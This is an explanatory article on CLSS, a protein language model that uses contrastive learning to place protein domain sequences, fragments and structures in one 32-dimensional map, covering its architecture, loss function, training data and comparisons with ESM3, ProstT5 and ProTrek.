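# CLSS: a protein language model that joins sequence and structure

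## What did the researchers release, and what problem does it address?

CLSS (Contrastive Learning Sequence–Structure) is a small AI model for comparing proteins, built to chart how all known proteins relate to each other. It takes either a protein's sequence, which is the order of the amino acids in its chain, or the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into, and computes 32 numbers that serve as a position in an abstract space. Similar proteins should have positions close together, and a protein's sequence should have the same position as its shape. Unlike AlphaFold, CLSS does not predict shapes, and it does not design new proteins.

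Five researchers built CLSS. Guy Yanai and Rachel Kolodny work in the computer science department of the University of Haifa, and Gabriel Axel and Nir Ben-Tal work in the biochemistry and molecular biology department of Tel Aviv University. Liam Longo is at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI), part of the Institute of Science Tokyo, and is also affiliated with the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science in Seattle. Yanai, Axel and colleagues described the model in *Contrastive learning unites sequence and structure in a global representation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 3 August 2026.

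By then the work had been public for eleven months. In September 2025 the team posted a first version on bioRxiv, a server where biologists share manuscripts before peer review, under the same title, *Contrastive learning unites sequence and structure in a global representation*. PNAS received the manuscript on 17 November 2025 and accepted it on 16 June 2026. Kolodny (2026) presented the model on 6 January 2026 in a seminar at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, *An AI-based holistic view of the protein universe*. According to the journal article, the team deposited the code on GitHub on 22 May 2026. The weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, are free to download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, on the page *CLSS (Contrastive Learning Sequence–Structure)*. Programmers can also install the model as a Python package, *CLSS*. The Hugging Face and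 package pages both list the 2025 preprint as the work to cite and omit the PNAS article, so they probably went up before August.

The general press was the last to cover CLSS. 何 (2026), in *AI創新模型繪製蛋白質宇宙全貌 助攻藥物研發與演化研究*, reported from Taipei on 13 September, based on an item on the website Bioengineer.org, that an international team had "recently" published an innovative tool. Readers could easily mistake September 2026, the date of the announcement, for the date of the invention. The story also places Yanai at ELSI, but the paper lists Yanai at Haifa and only Longo, among its five authors, at ELSI.

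The researchers changed how they described the model between the preprint and the journal article. The preprint's abstract ended with the claim that CLSS "reveals linkage between domains of seemingly separate lineages" and so significantly improves the understanding of "evolutionary design". The PNAS abstract drops both phrases and instead makes claims that readers can check against numbers, about agreement with expert classifications and accuracy on classification tasks. Peer review may well be the reason, though neither version explains the change. Evolution remains the motive for the work, and the article's first sentence says that maps of proteins are essential to understanding the forces that shaped them over the past 4 billion years.

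### Chains, folds and domains

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that link end to end. Cells use 20 types, and biologists write each type as a letter, so a protein's sequence looks like a line of text. They call each amino acid in the chain a residue. An average protein today has about 300 residues, according to ELSI's *The hidden language of life's early proteins* (2026), a press release about a different study by Longo's group. A chain of only 100 residues has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, roughly a 1 followed by 130 zeros, and only a tiny fraction of them have ever occurred in living things.

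In the cell, most protein chains fold into one specific shape, which determines much of what the protein can do, such as which molecules fit into its pockets and which other proteins it can bind to. According to ELSI's release, a chain that tried its possible shapes at random would need longer than the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold in a fraction of a second, so something in the sequence must narrow the search drastically, but biologists still do not fully understand how.

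Nearly every protein contains α-helices, where the chain winds into a tight coil, and β-strands, where it runs almost straight. Several strands lie side by side to form a sheet. The overall arrangement of helices and strands is the protein's fold. At the broadest level, biologists sort folds into four classes: all-α, all-β, α/β (helices and strands alternate along the chain) and α+β (helices and strands occupy separate stretches).

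Larger proteins usually consist of several domains, compact units that fold more or less on their own and recur in different proteins. The human signalling protein Src, for instance, contains a kinase domain, which attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and an SH2 domain, which recognises such phosphate groups. About a hundred other human proteins also have an SH2 domain. Because evolution has shuffled domains around, two proteins may be related in one part and unrelated in another. Biologists who want to trace relationships therefore compare domains, and so does CLSS. Yanai and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of a domain vary, and they advise users to split a protein into domains before giving it to the model.

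Evolutionary biologists care most about homology, which is descent from a common ancestor. Two protein domains either share an ancestor or don't, however similar they are. Nobody can observe this directly, so biologists infer it from similarities too extensive to be coincidence. The inference is easy when two sequences match at half their positions. When they match at fewer than about a quarter, comparing sequences no longer reliably distinguishes distantly related domains from unrelated ones, so biologists look to the domains' shapes for further evidence.

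### Where sequence and shape part ways

Proteins with different sequences can have the same shape, and proteins with similar sequences sometimes have different shapes. A single map of proteins is therefore not enough, because the map can change depending on whether it is built from sequences or structures.

Protein domains with no recognisable similarity in sequence can have much the same shape, often because they diverged from a common ancestor long ago. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in human muscle, and leghaemoglobin, which binds it in bean roots, descend from one ancestral protein and fold into the same bundle of helices, though fewer than a quarter of their residues match. Shape tends to outlast sequence because many substitutions leave the fold intact. But unrelated domains can also share a shape, since there are only so many stable ways to pack a few helices together. A map based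 on sequence alone would scatter distant relatives, while one based on shape alone would group them with unrelated domains that happen to look similar.

The reverse case, in which domains with similar or even identical sequences take radically different shapes, is rarer and more surprising. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, is a pair of helices in one state and a small barrel of strands in another, with the same sequence in both. Even so, many such cases are known. Yanai and colleagues tested their model on 9,899 domains from a collection of domain pairs with similar sequences and different topologies, compiled by the mathematician Peter Røgen. A map of shapes would place these close relatives far apart, without showing that their sequences are nearly the same.

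Yanai and colleagues call the relationship between protein sequence and structure many-to-many, and argue that the two kinds of data reflect different evolutionary timescales and processes. A map of all proteins would therefore need both kinds of data.

### Hierarchies, networks and maps

Biologists have mapped proteins in three main ways, which Kolodny and Ben-Tal compared in a 2014 commentary. The most influential is the hierarchy, which sorts proteins into groups within groups, much like the species, genera and families of zoology. Experts set the criteria and supervise the sorting. The researchers trained CLSS on data from one such database, ECOD, and used two others, CATH and SCOP, only for testing.

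ECOD, the Evolutionary Classification of Protein Domains, has five levels. The broadest, architecture, groups domains by the general arrangement of their helices and strands, such as a barrel or a three-layered sandwich. The next level, possible homology (the X-group), groups domains whose overall shapes suggest but don't establish a common ancestor. Within an X-group, the homology level (the H-group) groups domains whose common ancestry the curators consider established. The topology level then separates domains within an H-group if their chains take different paths through the helices and strands. The lowest level, family, groups domains with clearly similar sequences.

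The group numbers are hierarchical, so 207.1 is an H-group inside X-group 207. Each domain has a code, such as e6tjeA1 for domain 1 of chain A in entry 6tje of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures from laboratory experiments. ECOD now also covers structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which have greatly enlarged it.

CATH and SCOP follow similar principles with slightly different levels, here from the broadest to the narrowest:

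| Database | Levels |
|---|---|
| ECOD | architecture, possible homology (X-group), homology (H-group), topology, family |
| CATH | class, architecture, topology, homologous superfamily |
| SCOP | class, fold, superfamily, family |

In CATH, two domains must share a topology to belong to the same homologous superfamily, and SCOP likewise puts fold above superfamily. ECOD instead places homology above topology, so it can group two domains as relatives even if their folds have diverged. This makes ECOD more useful for studying how one fold turns into another.

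A major strength of hierarchical classifications is that the experts who build them weigh both sequence and structure, but these schemes can't capture similarities that don't fit into a few nested categories. The closest level that two ECOD domains share can be a family, a topology, an H-group, an X-group, an architecture or none of these, so the hierarchy distinguishes only six grades of similarity and omits any variation within a grade. Each domain also has exactly one place in the hierarchy, which curators assign mainly by considering the domain as a whole, so a resemblance confined to a short stretch of the chain goes unrecorded.

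Such stretches may hold some of the oldest evidence of how proteins evolved. P-loop NTPases and Rossmann enzymes, two very large groups of proteins, belong to different X-groups in ECOD, so the classification shows no relationship between them beyond a similar architecture. But Longo and co-workers argued in 2020 that both emerged from one ancestral fragment, a strand followed by a helix and another strand. If they are right, ECOD's strict hierarchy separates two groups that share an early common origin.

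Networks can show links between domains that hierarchies hide. Each domain is a dot, and a line joins two dots if their domains share a segment longer than a chosen minimum. A line can connect domains from different folds, or from groups that the curators regard as separate lineages. Ben-Tal and Kolodny published one such network with Nepomnyachiy in 2014, in "Global view of the protein universe".

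A drawback of these networks is that they need a cut-off for how long a similarity must be to link two domains. A high minimum excludes real but short similarities, while a low one lets chance matches begin to link everything to everything else. A link is also either present or absent, so two domains without one may fall just short of the cut-off or be completely different. Judging how far apart they are requires counting steps along a chain of intermediates, each of which may share a different segment with the next. According to Yanai and colleagues, networks also mostly reflect sequence similarity.

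The remaining option is a map on which each protein is a point and distance represents dissimilarity. Kolodny also contributed to a 2011 study that related proteins' positions on a map of structures to their functions. Maps don't require categories or a cut-off, and they can show gradual transitions. Researchers can colour them by any property to look for patterns.

However, geometry limits which relationships a map can show. Suppose that domain B shares one segment with A and a different segment with C, while A and C have nothing in common. A network can show this by linking B to both and leaving A and C unlinked. On a map, the distance from A to C can never exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If B is close to both, A and C cannot be far apart, so the map must misrepresent at least one of these relationships. Good maps have more than two dimensions, and flattening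 them for the page loses more information. A common flattening method, t-SNE, is designed to keep near neighbours close and gives much less weight to long distances.

The quality of a map also depends on its measure of distance. According to Yanai and colleagues, existing maps mainly capture similarity of structure, while networks mainly capture similarity of sequence. That description fits older maps, which start from the coordinates of atoms, better than newer ones, which often measure distance using language models. Many of those models were trained without structures.

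### Protein language models and embeddings

A protein language model is a neural network that learns from protein sequences in roughly the way a chatbot's underlying model learns from text. In the usual form of training, a program hides some residues in a sequence, the network predicts them, and the program adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions. This method, called self-supervised learning, needs no labels, so it can use every sequence in the databases.

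A network can learn some biology by guessing letters in a protein sequence, because the letters depend on each other for biological reasons. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, even if they are a hundred places apart in the chain. A network that guesses well has to learn these patterns, which give it some indirect information about the protein's shape.

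In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, Rives et al. (2021) trained a model on sequences alone, using 86 billion amino acids from 250 million sequences, and found information about biological properties in its internal representations. ESMC, a model that the research organisation Biohub released in May 2026, was trained on approximately 2.8 billion sequences, about eleven times as many.

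Mapping proteins relies on the network's embedding, the list of numbers by which it represents a protein on the way to its guesses, rather than on the guesses themselves. The network usually computes one such list, or vector, for each residue. Averaging these gives a single vector for the whole chain, with the same number of entries however long the protein is. Comparing two of these vectors takes only a little arithmetic, which is less work than aligning two sequences letter by letter or superimposing two structures. If a model scales all its vectors to length 1, as CLSS does, their dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) is 1 when the vectors coincide and falls as the angle between them grows. The squared distance between vectors *u* and *v* is then 2 − 2(*u*·*v*), so ranking proteins by dot product gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

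Proteins with nearby vectors should be similar, but the training described so far doesn't guarantee this or determine which kind of similarity the vectors will reflect. A network trained only on sequences learns about shape only indirectly, through whatever the sequences reveal about it. Yanai and colleagues object that most AI representations of proteins are based on sequences or structures alone and so neglect the interplay between them. Ranganath, Sami and colleagues, a separate group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, went further in *PROTALIGN* (March 2026), writing that protein language models do not consider structural information.

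Other models had already joined protein sequence and structure by 2025. Yanai and colleagues compare CLSS with three models that accept either one as input. ESM3 and ProstT5 learned to embed each kind of input individually, while ProTrek learned to place sequences, structures and written descriptions of proteins in one shared space. The PNAS article also cites S-PLM, an earlier model that applied contrastive learning to sequence and structure. This technique, which is central to CLSS, pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The Haifa, Tel Aviv and Tokyo researchers went further by trying to bring short fragments of sequence into the same space as well, aiming for a single coherent map on which it makes no difference what kind of data a domain came in as.

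Yanai and colleagues say it was not clear in advance that anyone could train a model to place full sequences, fragments and structures on one map. There was reason for doubt, because two domains can have similar sequences but different shapes. Their sequences should be near each other, and each sequence should be near its own shape, which forces the two shapes to be near each other even though they look nothing alike. A model that unites sequence and structure therefore has to compromise somewhere, and how often depends on how common such pairs are. Fragments make the conflict worse, because one short stretch of chain may occur in many domains of quite different shape and can lie next to only some of them.

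## How is the model built and trained?

CLSS consists of two neural networks, one for sequences and one for structures. Yanai and colleagues, who call these networks towers, took both from existing protein models and added a small layer to the end of each. They then trained the combined model on a large set of domains so that both networks would give nearly the same output for the same domain.

For the SH2 domain of Src, which has about 100 residues, the sequence tower takes the amino acid sequence and computes 480 numbers for each residue. The structure tower takes the positions of the domain's atoms and computes 1,536 numbers for each residue. CLSS averages each of these numbers over all the residues, leaving one list of 480 numbers and one of 1,536. An adapter, a single layer that multiplies a list by a matrix of learned weights, then reduces each list to a vector of 32 numbers. CLSS scales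 both vectors to length 1, which gives the domain two positions on the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions, one computed from its sequence and one from its structure.

Both towers are transformers, networks that process the numbers for each residue in a series of layers. Each layer updates a residue's numbers using information from the other residues, and a mechanism called attention sets how much each one contributes. By the last layer, the numbers for a residue describe it in its surroundings, so averaging across residues retains a good deal of information about how the chain is arranged, even though the average of a table doesn't depend on the order of its rows. Averaging does dilute small features, so a distinctive loop of five residues supplies less than 2% of the average for a domain of 300.

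### ESM2 and ESM3

The sequence tower began as ESM2, a protein language model from Meta. It learned by predicting hidden residues, and the quantity that this training reduces, known as the loss, is

loss = −(1/|*M*|) Σ<sub>*i* in *M*</sub> ln *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *M* is the set of hidden positions and *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability that the network gives to the correct amino acid at position *i*. A network that considers all 20 amino acids equally likely has a loss of ln 20, about 3.0. If it gives the right one a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and certainty brings it to 0.

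ESM2 was trained on UniRef, a collection that *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) puts at about 100 million unique sequences. Its attention patterns contain indirect information about protein shape. *A Protein Structure Prediction Approach Leveraging Transformer and CNN Integration* (2024) reports that transformers trained this way develop attention patterns that correspond to a protein's contact map, which shows which residues touch when the chain folds. *Endowing Protein Language Models with Structural Knowledge* (2024) notes that ESM2 comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, or weights. The Haifa and Tel Aviv researchers chose a version near the bottom of that range, with 35 million parameters in 12 layers.

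ESM3, the structure tower, is a larger and more versatile model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Its developers built it to generate new proteins, and they used it to make a fluorescent protein that matches its nearest known relative at only 58% of positions. They trained ESM3 on proteins written as several parallel rows of symbols. One row lists the amino acids, another describes the local arrangement of atoms around each residue, and further rows describe the protein's function. The developers hid symbols at random across the rows and trained the network to recover them from the rest. Recovering a hidden amino acid from a visible shape requires some knowledge of which residues suit which shapes, so ESM3 had probably learned much about the link between sequence and structure before anyone built CLSS. CLSS uses the smallest of the three versions of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

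Yanai and colleagues trained every weight in the sequence tower and both adapters, but froze the structure tower, ESM3, so its weights did not change. They describe this as a way to inject structural information into the sequence tower. Because ESM3 is fixed, nearly all the adjustment has to happen in the sequence tower.

CLSS follows LiT (locked-image text tuning), a method from image recognition, with structures in place of images and sequences in place of captions. LiT came after OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, which trained two towers, one for images and one for captions, to place both in one space. A Google team developed LiT by keeping an already trained image network fixed and training only the text tower to match it, and found that this worked better than training both. Whether freezing is also better for proteins remains open, since the comparisons that Yanai and colleagues describe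 did not include a version with ESM3 unfrozen. *Contrasting Sequence with Structure* takes the opposite approach with BioCLIP, which uses protein language models to help train a structure model, on the grounds that good structure models were scarce.

Freezing ESM3 saves a lot of computation because training doesn't have to compute updates for its 1.4 billion weights. But it also means that, on the structure side, training can adjust only the adapter, a 1,536 × 32 matrix with 49,152 weights. The adapter can select and reweight features of a protein's shape that ESM3 already represents, but it can't add features that ESM3 missed.

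The sequence tower's adapter is smaller still, at 480 × 32 weights, so nearly all of the roughly 36 million trained parameters are in the sequence tower. Yanai and colleagues compare this figure with 930 million parameters for ProTrek, 1.4 billion for ESM3 and 3 billion for ProstT5. The comparison is fair for embedding sequences, but embedding a structure with CLSS still requires running all 1.4 billion parameters of ESM3.

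### The contrastive loss

The towers' outputs are unrelated at first, and the contrastive loss aligns them. The training program takes a batch of 180 domains and computes a sequence vector and a structure vector for each. One of the two published versions, CLSS-sub, uses a random stretch of the sequence rather than the whole sequence. The program then takes the dot product of every sequence vector with every structure vector, which gives a 180 × 180 table of similarities. The 180 entries on the diagonal are for true pairs, and the other 32,220 are for mismatched ones.

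The article prints the loss as

*L*(*E*<sub>seq</sub>, *E*<sub>str</sub>) = CE(SoftMax(*E*<sub>seq</sub> · *E*<sub>str</sub><sup>T</sup> / τ)).

Here *E*<sub>seq</sub> and *E*<sub>str</sub> are the stacked sequence and structure vectors, and their product is the table of similarities. τ (tau) is a fixed number called the temperature. SoftMax turns each row of the table into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each entry and dividing by the row's total. CE, the cross-entropy, is the same measure that served for hidden amino acids: minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over all rows. Written out for *N* domains with similarities *s*<sub>*ij*</sub>, the formula becomes

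*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln [ exp(*s*<sub>*ii*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*ij*</sub>/τ) ].

CLSS is trained to match each sequence to the right structure out of 180, whereas ESM2 was trained to pick the right amino acid out of 20.

Three domains are enough to do the sum by hand. Suppose that a half-trained model gives these similarities (the numbers are invented) for myoglobin and for the SH2 and kinase domains of Src:

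| | Myoglobin structure | SH2 structure | Kinase structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myoglobin sequence | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| SH2 sequence | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kinase sequence | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

This example uses a temperature of 0.5. Dividing the first row by 0.5 gives 1.6, 0.2 and −0.4, and raising *e* to these powers gives 4.95, 1.22 and 0.67, which total 6.84. The model therefore assigns a probability of 4.95/6.84, or 72%, to the match between the myoglobin sequence and the myoglobin structure. The loss for this row is −ln 0.72, about 0.32. In the SH2 row, the correct structure gets 57%, for a loss of 0.56. In the kinase row, the correct structure gets only 39%, while the SH2 structure gets 47%, and the loss is 0.95. The average loss is 0.61. If the model had assigned equal probabilities to the three structures, the loss would have been ln 3, or 1.10.

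The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Differentiating the loss shows which way each similarity should move. If *p* is the probability of a true pair, the loss pulls that pair together with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, and it pushes each mismatched pair apart with a force proportional to that pair's own probability. The kinase sequence is therefore pulled towards its own structure with a force of 0.61 and pushed away from the SH2 structure with a force of 0.47 and from myoglobin's with a force of 0.14.

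The printed formula only measures how well each sequence is matched to its structure, while CLIP's loss also measures the reverse direction. The documentation page *contrastive learning* gives CLIP's loss as the average of an image-to-text and a text-to-image term, and *CCPL* (2023), a paper on another contrastive protein model, likewise averages a structure-to-sequence and a sequence-to-structure loss. The two directions can give different matches. In the example, the kinase sequence is closer to the wrong structure, but the kinase structure is closest to the right sequence (0.4, against 0.2 and −0.2 for the others). Applying SoftMax down the columns instead of along the rows gives a loss of 0.59, and CLIP's version would average this with the row-wise loss of 0.61.

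The researchers' model page, *CLSS (Contrastive Learning Sequence–Structure)*, describes the objective as "CLIP-style". This could mean that the training code averages the loss over both directions and the article's formula is a simplification, or only that the method resembles CLIP's. The difference probably matters little, because both versions of the loss reach their minimum with the same ideal arrangement of vectors, and even the one-way loss adjusts the structure vectors through the structure adapter.

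A related model provides direct evidence that a loss of this kind works. *S-PLM* plotted the sequence and structure embeddings of 25 proteins, picked at random from a test set of 500, before and after contrastive training. Before training, all the sequences lay in one region of the plot and all the structures in another. After training, each protein's two embeddings were closer together, and different proteins were farther apart. S-PLM also built on ESM2, using the version with 650 million parameters, but it had a different structure network from CLSS, so the result supports the method and not CLSS in particular.

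### Temperature

Dividing the similarities by a lower temperature turns the same lead into a higher probability. In the first row of the example, myoglobin's own structure leads by 0.7, which gives it a probability of 43% at a temperature of 2, 54% at 1, and 93% at 0.25.

Dot products between vectors of length 1 can never exceed 1 or fall below −1, so a high temperature makes certainty impossible. In the best conceivable arrangement, each sequence vector coincides with its structure vector and all 180 pairs keep an equal distance from each other. The dot product of two different domains is then −1/179, just below zero, and the loss is

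*L*<sub>min</sub> = ln(1 + 179 exp(−(180/179)/τ)).

No arrangement of the vectors can give a lower value. A model that guesses has a loss of ln 180, about 5.19, at any temperature. The table gives the lower limit for the four temperatures that Yanai and colleagues tried, and for 0.1:

| Temperature | Lowest possible loss | Probability of the right structure at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.69 | 0.9% |
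| 1 | 4.20 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

(The real limits for CLSS are somewhat higher, because at most 33 points can be equally far apart on a sphere in 32 dimensions.) At a temperature of 1, a model with a loss of 4.2 would therefore be almost perfect, even though guessing gives a loss of only 5.19. This also means that losses from runs at different temperatures can't be compared, which is presumably why the researchers judged their trial models in other ways.

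The paper evaluates the models with two measures, both computed on 50,000 domains kept out of training. The first is the distance between a domain's sequence and structure embeddings. The second is neighbourhood agreement, meaning how many of a domain's nearest neighbours among the sequences are also its nearest neighbours among the structures. Models trained at higher temperatures put a domain's sequence and structure embeddings closer together, but had lower neighbourhood agreement.

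Yanai and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it, though the formula suggests a reason. The pull on a true pair is proportional to 1 − *p*. At a temperature of 2, *p* can't get much above 0.9%, so the pull stays at 99% of full strength however close the pair is, and training keeps moving the two vectors closer together. The pushes fall almost evenly on all the other domains in the batch, so training does little to get the fine order of the neighbours right. At a low temperature, the pull weakens once the right structure scores clearly higher than the others, and the pushes concentrate on the closest wrong matches. This leaves the vectors in each pair farther apart but arranges the domains around them more accurately. The arrangement matters more for a map, because a model could make every distance small by crowding all proteins into one corner.

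The article's main text lists four candidate temperatures but doesn't make clear which one the published models use. If the researchers chose by neighbourhood agreement, it should be 0.25, the lowest. Agreement was still improving as the temperature fell to 0.25, and the researchers tried nothing lower, so a lower value may work even better. Lower values are common elsewhere. OpenMMLab's *contrastive head*, a standard software component for training image models, has a default of 0.1, and CLIP adjusts its temperature during training along with the weights.

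### Relatives in the same batch

The loss treats every pair off the diagonal as a mismatch, even when the two domains are close relatives. Related pairs treated this way are called false negatives. The loss pushes their domains apart, although the model is meant to put relatives near each other.

If leghaemoglobin were added to the worked example, its structure might have a similarity of 0.7 to the myoglobin sequence, a sensible value because the two proteins share an ancestor and a fold. The probability of the right answer for myoglobin would then drop from 72% to 45%, and the loss for the row would rise from 0.32 to 0.79. About 68% of the total push on the myoglobin sequence would be away from leghaemoglobin, its only relative in the batch. That share would be 89% at a temperature of 0.25 and 42% at a temperature of 2. Low temperatures, which keep neighbourhoods in good order, therefore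 also push hardest against relatives.

How often this happens depends on how the training data are distributed over families, and the distribution is very uneven. In *ECOD domain classification of 48 whole proteomes from AlphaFold Structure Database* (2024), Schaeffer, Zhang and colleagues studied the domains that ECOD gained from AlphaFold's predictions. They found a few homologous groups with very many members, including the immunoglobulin-like domains, the helix-turn-helix domains and the armadillo repeats. If a group makes up 2% of the training set, any member that appears in a batch is joined by 3.6 others from its group on average, and is the only one from its group about once in 37 times.

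Some of these relatives are almost copies. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that ECOD often splits proteins made of small repeats into several domains, so two repeats from a single chain can count as separate entries. If two domains in a batch are so alike that the network can't distinguish them, it can at best give each a probability of one half. Their loss then can't fall below ln 2 (about 0.69) at any temperature.

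False negatives, which are related domains that training pushes apart as if they were unrelated, probably spread a large family out rather than break it up. One reason is that any two particular domains rarely share a batch. The chance that a given relative is among the other 179 members of a batch is about 1 in 5,300, and the expected number of times the pair shares a batch over the whole of training is 0.015. The network also uses the same weights for all sequences, so a change that shifts the vector for myoglobin shifts the vectors for similar sequences in much the same direction. Finally, training pushes relatives away from the same unrelated domains, which tends to keep them on the same side of the sphere.

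How much of CLSS's space a protein family occupies may depend partly on how many of its members are in the database. Yanai and colleagues write that random sampling makes the most common families dominate the organisation of the space, and they consider this right for a model meant to represent the protein universe as it is. However, the database contains the proteins that biologists have sequenced and studied, which is not quite the same as the full range of proteins in nature.

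Smaller batches contain fewer false negatives, but also fewer of the difficult comparisons from which a model learns fine distinctions. CLSS's batches are small, with 180 domains each, whereas *ProtSent V2 35M*, another contrastive model built on the same 35-million-parameter ESM2, trained on batches of 1,024. CLSS trained on eight graphics processors (GPUs) at once, each with its own batch, and according to the article, the program compared domains only within each batch, not across all 1,440 domains.

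### Training data and computing

Yanai and colleagues randomly selected one million domains from ECOD's collection of experimental and predicted structures, then randomly split them into 950,000 for training and 50,000 for validation. Schaeffer and colleagues had added 746,349 domains from AlphaFold 2 predictions to an ECOD reference set of 898,379 domains from experiments. A random sample from a pool with those proportions would be a little under half predictions, so a good part of what CLSS learned about structure comes from another AI model's output rather than from experiments.

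The predicted structures cover the complete protein sets of 48 organisms. Sixteen are widely studied species, such as the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and the other 32 are involved in disease, such as the parasite that causes malaria. Only one of the 48 is an archaeon, although archaea are one of the three main branches of life. The experimental structures come from many more species, which partly makes up for this, but the sample is still lopsided for a model meant to represent all known proteins.

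Schaeffer and colleagues also had to leave out some residues, because only 66% of those they considered were in domains they could confidently assign to an H-group. Another 12% were in flexible linkers or disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, and a further 12% were in regions where AlphaFold's confidence was low. CLSS was therefore trained mostly on compact, well-folded pieces of protein, and there is no reason to trust its embeddings of disordered ones.

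CLSS was trained on sequences and structures without any ECOD labels, so it had no information about which family or fold they belonged to. Some of ECOD's expertise still influenced the training through the choice of where each domain begins and ends. For the predicted structures, Schaeffer and colleagues set these boundaries with a program that compares each protein with domains already in ECOD and takes AlphaFold's error estimates into account. Yanai and colleagues mention the boundaries as a limitation and recommend CLSS mainly for domains cut in ECOD's way, but argue that the boundaries don't reveal the labels. That seems right, since one can infer little about what a domain is related to from where it ends.

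Because the data were split at random, relatives of the same protein can fall in both the training and validation sets. The 50,000 validation domains are therefore new to the model, but many of their families are not. The researchers did this on purpose, reasoning that a map of protein space needs training data from all of it. As a result, their validation figures measure how consistently CLSS handles familiar kinds of domain, not how well it handles folds absent from its training data.

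Training lasted for 80 epochs, or passes through the data. At 1,440 domains per step, one epoch takes about 660 steps and the whole run about 53,000. The run took roughly four and a half days, or 864 processor-hours, on eight Nvidia A100 processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. A university group can afford that, and Yanai and colleagues suggest that others could train purpose-built models of the same design. Much of the total expense was in training ESM2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 2, which CLSS builds on for free.

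### Why 32 numbers?

The researchers trained versions of the model that output 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers. Versions with larger outputs placed a domain's sequence and structure slightly further apart. Neighbourhood agreement was best at 32, in the middle of the range, so unlike with temperature, the search probably found a value near the optimum.

Protein language models usually have much longer embeddings than CLSS. ESM2's smallest versions have hundreds of numbers per residue, and ProtSent, which aims at compact vectors, offers 64, 128 or 256. At the usual four bytes per number, a CLSS embedding takes up 128 bytes. The 1.81 million domains in the researchers' online viewer would need about 230 megabytes, which fits in a phone's memory, while vectors with ESM3's 1,536 numbers would need 11 gigabytes. Shorter embeddings also make searching for neighbours faster, in roughly the same proportion.

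Yanai and colleagues find it noteworthy that so few numbers are informative, and take this as a sign of the intricate evolutionary links between sequence, structure and function. The loss provides a simpler explanation. Matching a sequence with its structure requires features that can be worked out from both. If a surface residue is replaced by a similar one and the protein's shape stays the same, the change appears only in the sequence. Such a detail doesn't help to find the right structure, so training puts little pressure on the network to encode it in its 32 numbers. On this view, CLSS keeps the information that sequence and structure share, rather than all the information in each. That would suit a map of broad relationships, but it would make the embeddings a poor choice for predicting, say, the effect of a single mutation.

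The model page at first offered all five sizes for download, with 32 as the default. Their file names end in "r10", which fits the statement on the package page, *CLSS*, that training used stretches of at least 10 residues. A later version of the model page cites the PNAS article and instead lists two files, CLSS-full and CLSS-sub. CLSS-full, which was trained without fragments, has the higher neighbourhood agreement between whole sequences and structures.

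## Do a protein's sequence and structure land in the same place?

A protein domain should have the same position on a shared map whether a researcher supplies its sequence or its structure. CLSS-full, the version trained on whole sequences, comes close to this. When Yanai and colleagues looked up a domain's nearest neighbours among sequences and again among structures, 65% to 89% of the neighbours were the same. The figure was 31% to 42% for ProTrek, the only other model in the comparison designed to place sequences and structures in one space. CLSS-full is clearly ahead on this measure, but part of the gap may come from a mostly harmless quirk of contrastive models, and the tests used the kind of data that CLSS was trained on.

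### The datasets and the rival models

The researchers ran the comparison on three sets of domains. The ECOD set has 31,696 domains from the 109 largest X-groups and covers 16 architectures. The CATH set has 34,653 domains. The third set has 9,899 CATH domains from Peter Røgen's collection of pairs with similar sequences but differently arranged chains.

The ECOD and CATH sets come from thinned versions of the databases, which keep only one domain from each group that shares more than about 40% of its residues. Without thinning, a domain's nearest neighbours would often be near-copies of itself, which almost any model could find. However, the ECOD set is easier because it contains only folds with more than 50 domains, according to the package page, *CLSS*. This leaves out the small, rare families with the fewest examples in CLSS's training data.

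For every domain, each model computed one embedding from the structure, one from the full sequence and one from a random fragment of 20 to 60 residues. That makes 95,088 embeddings per model for the ECOD set, 103,959 for the CATH set and 29,697 for Røgen's.

The comparison models were ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek. ESM3, which CLSS uses as its structure tower, also accepts sequences. ProstT5 represents a structure as a string of letters, one for the local geometry around each residue, and its developers trained it to translate between these strings and amino acid sequences. Translating well requires learning a lot about both, but nothing in this training forces a sequence and its structure to have the same embedding. Yanai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect ESM3 or ProstT5 to place the two together.

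ProTrek is a fairer comparison because, like CLSS, it uses contrastive learning. But its developers also included written descriptions. This makes the task harder because a protein's sequence has to be near both its structure and its description, and the same description may suit thousands of proteins.

Two other models with the same aim are missing from the comparison. Yanai and colleagues cite *S‐PLM* but did not test it, and Ranganath and colleagues presented theirs in March 2026, four months after PNAS received the CLSS manuscript. Yanai and colleagues write that CLSS is the only protein language model to unite full sequences, fragments and structures in one map. They base this on a comparison with three other models, only one of which was designed to unite sequences and structures.

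### Separate clouds

The researchers used t-SNE to plot all of each model's sequence and structure embeddings together. For CLSS-full and CLSS-sub, the sequences and structures lie on top of each other and form nearly identical maps. For ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek, they occupy separate regions.

Yanai and colleagues argue that the separation in ProTrek's picture is unlikely to be an artefact of t-SNE, because the program isn't given labels for which points are sequences and which are structures. That seems right. They also take the separation as a sign that ProTrek organises sequences differently from structures. This is a stronger claim, because two clouds can be far apart and still have the same internal arrangement, like two copies of a street map at opposite ends of a table.

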